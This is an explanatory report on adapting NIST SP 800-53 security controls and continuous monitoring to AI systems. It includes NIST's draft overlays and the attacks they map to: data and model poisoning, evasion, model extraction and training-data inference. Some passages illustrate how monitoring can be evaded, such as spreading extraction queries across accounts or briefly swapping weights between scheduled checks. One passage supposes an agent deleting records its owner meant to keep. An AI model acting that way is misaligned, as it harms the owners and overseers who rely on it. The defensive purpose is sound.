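# Applying NIST SP 800-53 Security Controls to AI Systems and Verifying Them Continuously

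## What are the SP 800-53 controls, and how are they normally assessed?

NIST Special Publication 800-53 (SP 800-53) is a catalogue of security and privacy safeguards for computer systems and the organizations that run them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, has published it since 2005, and US federal agencies must apply it to their systems. A joint group from the Commerce Department, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies wrote the 492-page fifth revision, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020).

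Each safeguard in the catalogue is a control. Some controls are technical, such as a program that detects tampering with files. Others are physical, such as a lock on a server room, or administrative, such as a rule about who may approve a new account. NIST compares the catalogue to a toolbox from which an organization selects the controls that its risks and legal duties require.

### Who uses the catalogue

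The Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA) and Circular A-130, a White House budget office policy, make the controls mandatory for federal information systems. NIST's definition covers systems that belong to an agency, its contractor, or another organization acting for the agency, so a company that runs an AI model for an agency can be subject to the same controls as the agency. National security systems fall outside FISMA's requirements, but the committee that governs them has built its own baselines from the SP 800-53 catalogue.

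The catalogue is voluntary for everyone else, though NIST encourages state, local and tribal governments and private companies to consider it. Many adopters have or want a federal customer or funder. SaltyCloud's *NIST 800-53 Assessment*, a guide from a software vendor, gives the examples of a university that manages federal research data and a cloud provider seeking approval from FedRAMP, the US program that certifies cloud services for federal agencies.

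### How the catalogue is built

NIST sorts the controls into 20 families, each with a two-letter code. AC stands for access control, CM for configuration management, SR for supply chain risk management, and SI for system and information integrity. A control's name combines the family code with a number, so SI-7 is the seventh control in the integrity family. The numbers show only the order in which NIST added the controls, not their importance.

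Many controls have control enhancements, which are numbered additions that strengthen the control or make it more specific. AU-4, for example, requires an organization to set aside enough storage for its audit records. Its enhancement, AU-4(1), requires the organization to copy those records regularly to a different system. An organization that selects an enhancement must also implement the base control. SaltyCloud counts 1,196 controls and enhancements in all.

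NIST leaves blanks in the text of many controls, which it calls organization-defined parameters. For example, AU-4(1) has a blank for how often the organization copies its audit records. Some blanks accept any value, while others offer a fixed list of choices. The value an organization fills in becomes part of the control, and an assessor judges the system against the completed sentence. Two organizations can therefore both meet AU-4(1) while one copies its records every hour and the other every month.

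Few systems need the whole catalogue. A companion volume, SP 800-53B, gives baselines, which are starting sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. Open Security Architecture's *SI-07 Software, Firmware, and Information Integrity* lists SI-7 in the moderate and high baselines but not the low one. Organizations can also start from an overlay, a set of additions and changes to the controls for one kind of system or use. NIST has been preparing optional overlays for AI.

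The catalogue changes slowly. NIST issued Release 5.2.0 on August 27, 2025, with one new control (SA-24), two new enhancements and a revision to an SI-7 enhancement. NIST issued it in response to an executive order on cybersecurity and aimed it mainly at the safety of software updates and patches. The baselines did not change. NIST's *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls* (2016), a web page updated on July 24, 2026, still lists 5.2.0 as the newest release.

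### How an assessor tests one control

SI-7 covers the integrity of software, firmware and information. Its first part requires an organization to "employ integrity verification tools to detect unauthorized changes" to the software, firmware and information it has listed. Its second part requires the organization to take actions, which it also specifies, when it finds such a change. A common tool computes a cryptographic hash of each file, a short string that will almost certainly change if the file changes. The tool stores the hash, computes it again later and raises an alarm if the two do not match.

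That text alone does not tell an assessor what to look at, so NIST (2022) publishes matching assessment procedures in *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations*, known as SP 800-53A. According to ATO Pathways' *SI-7*, the assessor of that control first confirms that the organization has filled in its blanks by defining which software, firmware and information need checking, and what actions to take for each.

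The assessor then has six statements to confirm or reject. In SP 800-53A they run in two groups:

- The organization uses integrity verification tools to detect unauthorized changes to the listed software, to the listed firmware and to the listed information.
- The organization takes the defined actions when it detects an unauthorized change to the software, to the firmware or to the information.

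An assessor can gather evidence for these statements by examining, interviewing and testing. For SI-7, the assessor examines the integrity policy, the design documents, the configuration settings and the records that the verification tools produced when they found a change. The assessor also interviews system administrators and the staff responsible for integrity and security, and tests the tools themselves. SP 800-53A defines a test as exercising a mechanism or activity under specified conditions to compare its actual state or behavior with the expected one. For SI-7, that could mean altering a harmless file and checking whether the tools raise an alarm.

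The assessor does not have to do all of this. NIST's *Assessment Cases Overview*, a guide to worked examples of assessments, lets organizations choose the methods that give enough confidence at the lowest cost, and how thoroughly to apply them. At the basic level, an assessor checks a document for required content and obvious errors. At the comprehensive level, the assessor analyzes it thoroughly. The number of items assessed also ranges from a representative sample at the basic level to a "sufficiently large" one at the comprehensive level. NIST wrote these examples for an older revision of the catalogue and will not produce new ones, but it still allows assessors to use them as a model.

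Assessors who check only a sample of systems can miss failures. Suppose an organization has 200 servers and the integrity tool is missing from 10 of them. An assessor who picks 10 servers at random will miss every faulty one about 59% of the time. A larger sample reduces this risk, and an automated check of all 200 servers removes sampling error.

How an organization fills in a control's blanks matters as much as the sample. If it lists its operating systems under SI-7 but leaves out the files that hold an AI model, an assessor can correctly find that it meets the control as completed, although nobody is checking the model for tampering. A favorable finding therefore means little to a reader who does not know how the organization filled in the control, which is one reason to take seriously NIST's warning that assessments "are not about checklists, simple pass/fail results".

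### From categorizing a system to monitoring it

Assessment is one step in the NIST Risk Management Framework, a cycle that Circular A-130 requires federal agencies to follow. NIST sets out the framework in SP 800-37 and describes it as technology neutral, so that an organization can apply it to an AI system without changing the method. The organization prepares, categorizes the system, selects controls, implements them, assesses them, seeks authorization and then monitors. A hypothetical agency that wants a model to sort benefit claims would go through the steps as follows.

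In the Categorize step, the agency estimates how much harm would follow if the system leaked its information, if someone corrupted that information, or if the system stopped working. It rates each kind of harm as low, moderate or high, and the highest rating becomes the system's category. For example, if a leak of claimants' records would do moderate harm and an outage would do low harm, the whole system is rated moderate.

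In the Select step, the agency tailors the moderate baseline by adding or removing controls to suit the system and filling in the values that the controls leave blank. It records the result in the system security plan, which describes the system, the controls that apply and how the agency meets them.

In the **Implement** step, the agency puts the controls in place, but it does not have to build every one itself. If its data center already has guards and locked doors, the new system can inherit those safeguards, which NIST calls common controls. NIST cautions that a system owner cannot assume an inherited control is adequate just because it has the right identifier. The owner has to check how the provider filled in the blanks in the control's text.

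**Assess.** Assessors follow the SP 800-53A procedures for the selected controls and write an assessment report. For each weakness they find, the agency enters a planned remedy in the plan of action and milestones (POA&M). The POA&M is in effect the list of open weaknesses, and the agency must update it as new findings come in.

**Authorize.** The authorization package consists of the security plan, the assessment report, the POA&M and, if there is one, the privacy plan. A senior official reads the package and grants an authorization to operate if they accept the remaining risk. Under control CA-6, this official must be a federal employee and is accountable for the risk. A system can be authorized with problems still to fix, which are listed in the POA&M.

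**Monitor.** The agency watches the system and its surroundings for changes, keeps assessing controls, and updates the three documents. The official renews the authorization at an interval the agency sets, or keeps it in force as long as monitoring provides enough evidence.

### What the catalogue already requires: CA-2 and CA-7

SP 800-53 itself calls for both planned assessments and continuous monitoring, through two controls in the same family. CA-2, control assessments, governs the planned examination that ends in a report. CA-7, continuous monitoring, governs the checks made between these examinations and can supply much of their evidence.

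| | CA-2, control assessments | CA-7, continuous monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| What the organization prepares | An assessment plan that names the controls, the procedures and the team | A monitoring strategy with metrics for the system |
| Who has a say beforehand | The authorizing official or a representative approves the plan | The strategy must fit the one for the whole organization |
| How often | One blank, for the frequency of assessment | Separate blanks for monitoring, for assessing effectiveness and for reporting |
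| What comes out | An assessment report | Regular status reports, and a response to what the analysis finds |
| Independent assessors | Enhancement CA-2(1) | Enhancement CA-7(1) |

The two controls overlap by design. CA-7 includes ongoing control assessments, and NIST lets an organization use results from continuous monitoring to meet its annual assessment requirement under FISMA. The results must be current, relevant to whether the control works, and produced by sufficiently independent assessors. The independence requirement limits automation because independent assessors may not assess their own work. A development team that writes the checks, runs them and reports the results has not supplied an independent assessment, however often the checks run.

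CA-7, the control for continuous monitoring, requires organizations to check their controls repeatedly but lets them decide how often. NIST explains that "continuous" means often enough "to support risk-based decisions", and that different controls may need different frequencies. An organization could check one control every hour and another every quarter and describe both as continuous monitoring. A separate guide, SP 800-137, describes how to set up the monitoring program. An agency that relies mainly on a yearly assessment usually does so because of its own parameters and habits, which it can change without waiting for a new revision of SP 800-53.

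Organizations have an incentive to maintain a robust monitoring program because NIST expects it to reduce the need for separate reauthorizations. With such a program, the authorizing official always has a recent version of the authorization package.

### Checking that a control is in place and checking that it works

NIST defines a control's effectiveness by whether the organization has implemented it correctly, whether it operates as intended, and whether it produces the desired outcome. An implementation check, which FedRAMP calls verification, establishes that a control is in place as documented, while an effectiveness check, which FedRAMP calls validation, establishes that the control has its intended effect.

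For example, suppose the system security plan allows outside computers to reach a server only through port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic. To check implementation, a script compares the firewall's settings with the rule in the plan. To check effectiveness, a computer outside the network tries to connect to the server through other ports, and the check fails if any connection succeeds.

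Either check can pass while the other fails, so a program that runs only one kind will miss some faults. The rule may be correct for IPv4, the older internet addressing system, while the server also accepts connections over IPv6, the newer one, for which nobody wrote a rule. The settings then match the plan, but the server is still exposed. Or someone may have deleted the rule, but every outside connection fails because the server has no other services running on the day of the test. The effectiveness check then passes, but the server will be exposed as soon as an administrator starts a new service.

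Implementation checks are usually easier to automate, because a script only has to compare a setting with a written value. For effectiveness checks, someone has to decide what the control should achieve and design a test that could show it failing. SP 800-53 includes several such tests in its SI family, which FedRAMP's *system and information integrity* reprints for cloud providers. Under SI-3(6), the organization introduces harmless test code into its own system and verifies that the malware protection detects it. SI-4(9) calls for regular tests of intrusion-monitoring tools. SI-6 requires an organization to verify that chosen security functions operate correctly, such as at startup or at a set frequency, and to alert named staff when a test fails.

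CA-7(4), the fourth enhancement to CA-7, makes a similar division between compliance monitoring, which verifies that the required measures are in place, and effectiveness monitoring, which determines whether they continue to work. It also adds change monitoring, which looks for changes to the system or its environment that could affect risk. Change monitoring deserves particular attention for AI systems because so much of an AI system can change.

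### The parts of a machine-learning system

A conventional program does what its programmers wrote. A machine-learning system gets much of its behavior from data, and it has some parts that a conventional program lacks:

- **Training data** is the collection of examples from which the model learns. It may include documents, images, records of past decisions or people's ratings of earlier answers.
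- **Weights** are the numbers that training produces, often many billions of them. They determine how the model responds to an input, and in storage they are ordinary files that someone can copy, replace or alter.
- **The pipeline** is the chain of code, tools and machines that collects the data, trains and tests the model, and moves the finished weights into use.
- **The inference service** is the software that loads the weights, receives requests and returns the model's answers. The organization may run it on its own computers or rent it from another company.
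- **Prompts** are the inputs to the model. They include the user's request, any documents that the software attaches to it, and the standing instructions that the operator places in front of it.
- **Outputs** are what the model returns. An output may be text for a person to read or, where the operator has connected the model to other software, a command for that software to carry out.

The familiar controls apply to the servers, networks, user accounts and storage around these parts as they do in any other system.

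All six parts can change between yearly assessments. A team may retrain the model on new data, replace the weights or rewrite a standing instruction, and an outside provider may update the model on its own schedule. The latest assessment report then no longer describes the system in use.

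## Which controls apply to an AI system, and how are they adapted?

SP 800-53 has no family of controls for AI. An organization that wants to protect a model's weights or training data has to work out which general controls apply and what each one means for a system that learns from data. NIST is preparing overlays to help with this. Slides from NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026) list earlier overlays for industrial equipment, high-performance computing, national security systems and the government's most valuable systems.

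### NIST's overlay project

NIST published a concept paper for the project, Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), in August 2025 and presented it at a virtual event that September (NIST, 2025). The paper proposed five use cases, which NIST describes in *COSAiS Use Cases*. NIST plans to cover them in four Interagency Reports (NISTIRs) and explain the method in a further volume, NISTIR 8605.

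| Use case | What it covers | Planned report |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive AI | Models that use past data to predict outcomes, for example to review resumes or assess credit | NISTIR 8605A |
| Generative AI | Models that create text, images, audio or video in response to prompts | NISTIR 8605B |
| AI developers | Controls for organizations that build models | NISTIR 8605C |
| Single agent | An AI system that plans and acts with limited human supervision | NISTIR 8605D |
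| Multiple agents | Several such agents that coordinate their actions | NISTIR 8605D |

Unlike the other overlays, the one for developers starts from two existing NIST documents, whose practices NIST wants to map to SP 800-53 controls. SP 800-218A is a guide to secure development practices for generative AI, and it identifies the parts of a model that matter most for security. AI 800-1 is a set of draft guidelines on the misuse of powerful models.

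The project is running late. NIST first aimed to issue a public draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In January 2026, NIST (2026) released an annotated outline of the predictive AI overlay and set a new target of issuing drafts of NISTIR 8605 and 8605A by the fiscal year's third quarter, which ended on June 30.

NIST does not appear to have released either draft. The project's web page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, offers only the January outline for download, although NIST updated the page on October 20, 2026. Work has continued, since the agenda of NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026) included an overview of the overlays on April 28. In January, NIST planned to finish the whole series in 2027 if it had the resources. For now, an organization that wants NIST's advice on tailoring SP 800-53 to AI has a 12-page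 discussion draft about one kind of AI.

The October update also renamed COSAiS as Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). NIST made the change because an executive order of September 29, 2026, on "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", requires federal departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". NIST left its older documents as they were.

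The order renames the technology without changing it. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people, but in NIST documents from after the order, even a simple model that ranks resumes is an "SI system". SI was already the code for a family of controls, so "SI-4" still refers to a control, while "SI agent" is NIST's new term for an AI agent.

### From attacks to controls

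NIST's method starts with what an attacker might do. It takes the attacks from *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy that NIST published in 2025 as AI 100-2e2025. The taxonomy sorts attacks by what the attacker wants to achieve: to make the model useless, to make it give wrong answers, or to learn something private. Each attack has an identifier, and the January outline cites these identifiers beside each control. The ones that matter most for predictive AI are these:

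- **Data poisoning.** The attacker adds or alters training examples so that the model learns the wrong thing. In targeted poisoning, the model goes wrong only on a few inputs that the attacker has chosen.
- **Model poisoning.** The attacker changes the model itself, for instance by altering its weights.
- **Evasion.** The attacker leaves the model alone and alters an input so that the model misjudges it.
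- **Model extraction.** The attacker sends the model many queries and uses the answers to work out how it is built or to train a copy.
- **Privacy attacks on training data.** The attacker uses the model's answers to rebuild training records (reconstruction), to find out whether a certain record was among them (membership inference), or to learn general facts about them (property inference).

NIST then maps each attack to the SP 800-53 controls that could prevent or limit it, marks which of those controls the organization should already have, and finally tailors the controls to a use case.

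The outline has two such use cases. In one, a company feeds its own sensor data to a model that predicts when machines will fail and orders repairs. In the other, a model reads job applicants' resumes, predicts who will succeed and does the initial screening. The company updates this model after interviews and hires. Both cases cover models on the organization's own computers and models that another company hosts.

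How easily an outsider can attack a model depends partly on where its data comes from. Anyone can apply for a job, so anyone can submit text to the hiring model. If the company later trains the model on those applications, an outsider can also influence the training data. Poisoning the maintenance model would be harder for an outsider, who would first need access to the sensors or the stored readings.

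For the second step, NIST assumes that the organization has rated its AI system as moderate impact and implemented the whole moderate baseline. It also assumes a working security program, including a process to assess and monitor controls. This keeps the overlay short, because NIST can leave out the hundreds of controls that any moderate system needs. However, an organization without the baseline, such as a small company, would protect very little by adopting only the overlay's controls. NIST asked for comments on this assumption and said it might revise it.

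The outline covers 11 controls and control enhancements in full and names 48 more as candidates. These 59 make up about 5% of the catalogue. Five of the 11 are already in the moderate baseline, and the other six would be new to an organization that has only that baseline.

Tailoring can change a control's requirement, its organization-defined parameters, or its discussion (the explanatory text below the requirement). NIST provides new discussion text for all 11 controls, suggests a parameter value for only one, RA-5, and changes none of the requirements.

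Discussion text helps an organization understand a control but isn't binding. Of the five controls that a moderate system already has, the outline would therefore change the requirements an assessor checks only for RA-5. An organization can make the rest of the advice assessable by writing it into its own system security plan. This gives assessors, and anyone who wants to automate a test of the control, a definite statement to check.

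### What changes in six controls

The table gives the attacks that NIST cites for six of the 11 controls.

| Control | In the moderate baseline? | Attacks cited |
|---|---|---|
| AC-6, least privilege | Yes | Data poisoning; model poisoning that makes the model unusable |
| CM-2, baseline configuration | Yes | Targeted poisoning; model poisoning that corrupts the model's answers |
| CM-4, impact analyses | Yes | Evasion |
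| RA-5, vulnerability monitoring and scanning | Yes | Targeted poisoning; model poisoning that corrupts the model's answers |
| SC-7(10), prevent exfiltration | No | Model extraction; reconstruction; membership inference; property inference |
| SI-4(2), automated tools for real-time analysis | Yes | Model extraction |

**AC-6** requires an organization to give users and the programs acting for them only the access they need for their tasks. In its new text, NIST extends this idea to every account that interacts with the model. It suggests separate identities for the training pipeline, the inference service and the software that monitors the model. It also suggests limiting each service account to particular datasets, model files and computing resources.

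In the hiring system, the training pipeline could read past applications and write a new weights file. The inference service could read that file but not change it. An attacker who took over the inference service could then interfere with its answers but could not poison the stored model. NIST adds that the right permissions will change as the model moves from training to use, so permissions that were correct during training may be too broad once the model is in use.

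Least privilege (AC-6) only partly protects against data poisoning. It keeps the training data from people who should not have access to it, but a fake applicant who submits misleading resumes is using the system as its owner permits. The company needs other controls for bad data that arrives through the public form.

**CM-2** requires an up-to-date record of how the system is set up, called its baseline configuration. (This is unrelated to the baselines in SP 800-53B.) A typical baseline configuration lists each server's operating system, installed software and settings. NIST's text adds the machine-learning frameworks and libraries, the model architecture, the data pipeline settings and the model's configuration files. Without this record, nobody can tell whether the model in use is the one the organization approved.

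Models that keep learning make this harder. If the company retrains its hiring model after every round of interviews, the weights are supposed to change, so a difference from last month's record does not by itself indicate an unauthorized change. The company has to decide whether each retraining creates a new baseline configuration and who approves it. NIST includes "dynamic models" in the scope of CM-2 but does not say how to make these decisions. It also assigns CM-2 to the training and maintenance stages but not to deployment, which is odd, since an attacker can replace a weights file during deployment.

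**CM-4** requires an organization to analyze how a change would affect security and privacy before making it. NIST warns that a minor configuration change can significantly alter a predictive model's behavior, and might introduce bias or reduce its accuracy. The analysis should therefore cover the infrastructure, software libraries and data pipeline, and consider the model's behavior as well as security and privacy.

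Reviewers usually need an experiment to judge a change that affects a model, whereas they can often judge a small change to ordinary software by reading it. Suppose the hiring team upgrades the library that extracts dates from resumes. The team could run the old and new versions on the same 10,000 past applications and count how many decisions differ. If 300 applicants move from "interview" to "reject", somebody has to decide whether that is acceptable, and NIST proposes no threshold.

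The outline gives no reason for pairing CM-4 with evasion. One plausible link is that a change to the model or its software can make the model easier to fool, so the analysis should include altered inputs as well as ordinary ones. But most of NIST's text for this control would apply equally to accidents and attacks.

**RA-5** requires vulnerability scans but leaves their frequency to the organization. NIST suggests scanning at deployment, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals based on the organization's risk. It also advises extending the scans to machine-learning frameworks, specialized libraries that change often, and model files.

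The suggested value ties scanning to events as well as the calendar. A team that scans quarterly and retrains weekly will produce about 13 models between scans. Under NIST's wording, each significant retraining would call for its own scan. However, the outline does not define "significant", and the organization still chooses the interval for the third occasion.

Scanning also helps less against poisoning than the table suggests. A conventional scanner compares installed software with a list of known flaws, so it can find a flawed library through which an attacker might reach the weights. Some model files can also carry code that runs when a program opens them, and a scanner can look for that. But a model trained on poisoned examples may contain no flawed software, and its weights look like any other long list of numbers.

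**SC-7(10)** requires an organization to prevent exfiltration, the unauthorized removal of information from a system, and to test at a frequency it chooses whether information can get out. Security teams usually look for unusual transfers, such as a large file sent to an unknown address. A model can also leak information through its normal answers, in messages that look routine and without any file leaving the network. For example, an outsider could submit a particular person's resume and infer from the model's unusually confident score that the company had trained the model on it.

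NIST therefore wants protection against the removal of the model's algorithms and training data "as a function of application usage". It suggests testing for places where an attacker could feed in data that helps extract more, because an attacker who already knows a good deal can extract more. NIST says the frequency of testing may depend on how sensitive the data is and how critical the system is. It suggests no value for the blank, though it does for RA-5.

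NIST applies SC-7(10) only to the deployment and maintenance stages, reasoning that a leak during training may do less harm and that ordinary IT measures may be able to prevent it. This reasoning may hold for a resume screener, but it is a poor fit for a laboratory whose unreleased weights are its most valuable property.

**SI-4(2)** requires automated tools that analyze system events in near real time. NIST's text calls for monitoring every interaction with the training data and algorithms, and all activity around the deployed model. The tools should detect attempts at poisoning or evasion, as well as activity outside the model's normal range that may indicate extraction, and alert staff according to thresholds the organization sets.

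The control's effectiveness depends on those thresholds. Suppose an attacker needs 50,000 answers to train a useful copy, and the tool raises an alarm when an account sends more than 1,000 queries in a day. An attacker who tried to collect all the answers in one day from a single account would set off the alarm. With 100 accounts, the attacker could send 500 queries from each that day without setting it off. To detect this, the organization would need a tool that also compares activity across accounts.

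NIST's text for SI-4(2) discusses poisoning and evasion, but the only attack it cites is model extraction. NIST also cites model extraction for SC-5(3), which covers detecting denial-of-service attacks, even though NIST's taxonomy has a separate entry for attacks that waste a model's energy and time. These mismatches may be slips in an early draft. But the method depends on mapping attacks to controls, so an organization that relied on this mapping to choose its controls would end up with the same gaps.

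The remaining four controls are adapted in similar ways. Under SA-11(2), developers keep their list of threats up to date and track vulnerabilities in the model, datasets and tools. SA-15(1) requires quality metrics, and NIST expects organizations not to deploy a model that fails them. Under SA-15(8), developers apply lessons from earlier systems. SI-3(8) covers the detection of unauthorized commands, including those hidden in data sent to the model.

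### Continuous monitoring and the other candidates

Some of the 48 candidates seem central to AI. An organization would use SI-7 to check the weights for tampering, SR-4 concerns the origin of components and data, and SI-10 and SI-15 cover the filtering of inputs and outputs. Others are more surprising, such as an enhancement on automatic voltage controls for power equipment. At the January workshop, NIST asked whether the list was too long or too short, and whether there was a "magic number" of controls beyond which an overlay becomes unusable.

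CA-7, the control for continuous monitoring, is also a candidate, but NIST has not tailored it. The overlay therefore has no guidance on which metrics to track for a model, how often to check them, or how often to test whether an organization's controls work. The outline uses "continuous" as a life-cycle label for five of the 11 worked controls, alongside training, deployment and maintenance, but the label does not set a frequency.

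The gap stands out because NIST has argued elsewhere for more monitoring. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, in support of a "continuous-monitor-and-update" security model for AI. Such a proof can support the general case for monitoring, but someone still has to choose the metrics and intervals for a particular system.

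### SAFE-AI and the SL5 draft

Two other projects have adapted SP 800-53 to AI, for different readers. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, published its SAFE-AI report in 2025. Much like NIST's outline, the report starts with threats and moves to controls, but it takes the threats from ATLAS, MITRE's public collection of techniques for attacking AI systems. It sorts the threats by the part of the system at risk: the surrounding environment, the AI platform, the model or the data.

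SAFE-AI is most useful to assessors. NIST's outline covers what an organization should consider when it puts a control in place, whereas SAFE-AI also suggests questions to ask the people who run the system. An interview can reveal that nobody has considered the model weights under SI-7, but an assessor would still need to test whether a control works.

The SL5 draft standard is for frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most capable models. Its name comes from a 2024 report on protecting model weights by RAND, a research organization. The report described five levels of security, and the fifth and highest is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. Such attackers, whose main target is the weights, are far more capable than those a moderate baseline is designed to stop.

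Like NIST's planned reports, the SL5 draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, but it covers only measures with long lead times, which a laboratory has to begin well before it needs them. For example, a laboratory can install new logging software in weeks, but it cannot quickly rebuild a data center that it designed without strong security.

The draft specifies no controls from the audit (AU) or assessment (CA) families, probably because of its scope. The omission does not imply that a laboratory can do without them. A laboratory that followed only the draft would have strong defenses but no instructions on what to record or how often to check that the defenses still work. It would have to take those instructions from the ordinary baselines or write its own.

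None of the three documents fully covers continuous verification. NIST has not yet tailored CA-7, SAFE-AI supports assessors at the time of an assessment, and the SL5 draft omits the relevant control families. An organization can use these documents to help choose its AI controls, but has to design most of the continuous checking itself.

### Does AI need new controls?

NIST's starting position is that AI mostly does not need new controls. It told the January workshop that the controls for AI will "largely be similar to those required for any type of software". Many organizations already use SP 800-53, and assessors can keep using the procedures in SP 800-53A. Security chiefs had also said that their teams were already fully occupied, and the wider security community had said that NIST should build on existing frameworks and identify what is new.

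In early 2026 NIST asked for comments on the security of AI agents. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), the most common position in the filings was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks, including SP 800-53, rather than build a separate one. Amazon, Microsoft and the trade associations ITI and USTelecom were among those that took this position. Large suppliers have a commercial interest in it, because they have already paid to comply with the existing controls and would have to pay again for a new regime. But the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, took the same position without that interest.

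NIST's own summary of the comments, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), is a little more cautious. It reports wide agreement among commenters that agents bring novel threats, and that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting to deal with agents satisfactorily.

At the January workshop, NIST asked participants whether they had encountered AI risks that SP 800-53 does not address well, and whether any such gaps should be handled in the overlay, in the catalogue itself or in separate guidance. It also asked whether the moderate baseline covers the risks of AI at all.

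The comments NIST has summarized are mainly about the Cyber AI Profile, another document from the same workshop. The profile applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a broader and less detailed guide than SP 800-53, to securing AI systems, using AI for defense, and resisting attacks that use AI. It was still a draft in August 2026, when NIST published the *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop #1* by Megas, Patrick and Snyder (2026).

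Several of the comments are still relevant to the overlays. In a preview of the workshop's results, NIST reported that participants thought agents might need special treatment in all three areas and commonly found AI systems hard to test. They asked for use cases, worked examples and a machine-readable format. They also asked NIST not to be too specific, because detailed guidance would soon become outdated. The abstract of NIST's full workshop report from August 2026 lists similar themes, including attack surfaces and the stability of the profile over time.

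Most of these are requests for better guidance, and none is clearly a request for a new control. This somewhat supports NIST's position, though people who come to discuss a profile of an existing framework are likely to favor existing frameworks.

The January outline also supports NIST's position, since it adapts 11 controls without rewriting any requirements. The catalogue's general wording makes this possible. SI-7 covers "information", so an organization can list its model weights there. AC-6 covers programs that act for users, which describes an AI agent quite well. But NIST set out to show how existing controls could be adapted, and chose the 11 as illustrations. It also invited proposals for controls that SP 800-53 does not have, which leaves open the possibility that new ones are needed.

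For predictive AI, the more pressing problem is that the advice is not binding. An organization could pass an assessment of CM-2 with a complete record of its servers and no record of its model. NIST could fix this without adding a control by changing the requirement in the overlay so that the baseline configuration must include the model. The outline has a column for such changes, but it is empty for all 11 controls.

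The case for new controls is stronger for agents. The Technology Policy Institute notes that NIST's request for comments raised the possibility that a model could do damage without being attacked. It might follow its instructions literally but in a way its owner did not intend, or pursue the wrong objective. Suppose an agent with permission to tidy a database deletes records it should have kept. The model's weights still match their stored hash, the account has the right to delete, and there is no intruder to detect.

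Existing controls can limit such damage. The owner could withhold permission to delete under AC-6, and monitoring tools under SI-4 might detect a sudden increase in deletions. SA-15(1) comes closest to addressing the cause, because an organization could make good behavior in such situations one of its quality metrics. However, none of the 11 worked controls directly requires testing whether a model does what its owner intended when nobody is attacking it.

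NIST's method may also tend to miss this kind of failure, because it starts from a list of attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft of that list's next edition, came out on November 9, 2026 as SP 2400-102. NIST (2026) describes it as focused on attacks on agents, with a new index for them, and is taking comments until December 18. The new edition should give NISTIR 8605D a much better account of what attackers can do to an agent, but NISTIR 8605D will need another starting point for harm that an agent causes without an attacker.

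## How does continuous verification of a control work?

NIST's AI overlays do not yet explain how to check a control repeatedly, so an organization has to start from NIST's general guidance. SP 800-137 covers how to set up a monitoring program, and Interagency Report 8011 (IR 8011) covers how to turn controls into automated tests.

One example is the agency that wants a model to sort benefit claims. It downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, and fine-tunes it by training it further on past claims. The agency runs the model on eight of its own servers and retrains it every month. It has rated the system as moderate impact.

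### Setting up a monitoring program

Dempsey, Chawla and colleagues (2011), in *Information Security Continuous Monitoring (ISCM) for Federal Information Systems and Organizations*, the full title of SP 800-137, divide the work into six steps. The claims agency could go through them as follows:

1. Define a strategy. Senior officials decide how much risk they will tolerate and what they need to know. They might want to hear within an hour if a server is running weights that nobody approved.
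2. Establish a program. The agency chooses its measures and how often to collect each one. One measure could be the percentage of servers whose weights match the approved version.
3. Implement the program. Staff and software collect the data.
4. Analyze the data and report the findings.
5. Respond. The agency fixes each problem, or an official decides to accept, transfer or reject the risk.
6. Review and update the strategy and the program. If the agency starts to retrain its model every week, for example, a monthly check is no longer enough.

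Automation helps most with steps 3 and 4. Dempsey and colleagues encourage it but warn that an organization cannot monitor itself efficiently using only automated or only manual processes. Controls that a tool cannot easily check still need regular assessment.

### Choosing how often to check

In both SP 800-137 and CA-7, "continuous" means often enough to support sound decisions about risk. SP 800-137 notes that data collection, "no matter how frequent, is performed at discrete intervals".

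Under SP 800-137, an organization should check a control more often if the control changes often, if the system has a high impact level, if the control performs a critical function (as a firewall does), or if earlier assessments found weaknesses in it. The organization should also consider its risk tolerance, current information about threats and vulnerabilities, and any reporting deadlines. The guide has no formula for combining these factors, so two agencies could reasonably choose different intervals.

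Estimating how long a fault would go undetected can help in choosing how often to run a check. If a fault is equally likely to begin at any time and lasts until somebody fixes it, a check that runs every *T* hours will find it after *T*/2 hours on average and *T* hours at worst. An hourly check finds the fault after about 30 minutes on average, and a yearly check after about six months.

Scheduled checks are more likely to miss brief faults. If an intruder replaces the weights for 10 minutes and then restores the originals, an hourly check has a one-in-six chance of running during the swap. A check that starts whenever the weights change would avoid this problem. *Testable Controls and Security Capabilities for Continuous Monitoring* (Takamura and Licata, 2025), a draft revision of the first volume of IR 8011, rates such event-driven tests as the timeliest kind but notes that they are not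 always feasible.

A trigger also has to detect the event. The agency's deployment tool can start a check whenever someone uses it to install a new model, but an intruder who copies a file straight onto a server bypasses the tool. The agency therefore needs scheduled checks as well as triggered ones.

### Comparing the desired state with the actual state

The IR 8011 method compares a system's desired state with its actual state. The desired state is what the organization has decided should be true of the system, and the actual state is what a tool finds there. If the two differ by more than the organization allows, the tool records a defect. NIST called the tests "defect checks" in the 2017 edition, while the 2025 draft calls each unacceptable difference a "non-conformance".

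Takamura and Licata give the example of a policy that locks an account after three failed login attempts. The desired state is a setting of three on every device the policy covers. If a tool finds a device with a setting of five, it reports a mismatch. A setting of two would also be a mismatch, unless the organization has defined an acceptable range that includes it.

Both states must be in a form that a computer can compare. A computer can't test "lock accounts after repeated failures" until someone replaces "repeated" with a number. The organization-defined parameters in SP 800-53 often supply that number, so an agency that defines them vaguely will struggle to automate its checks.

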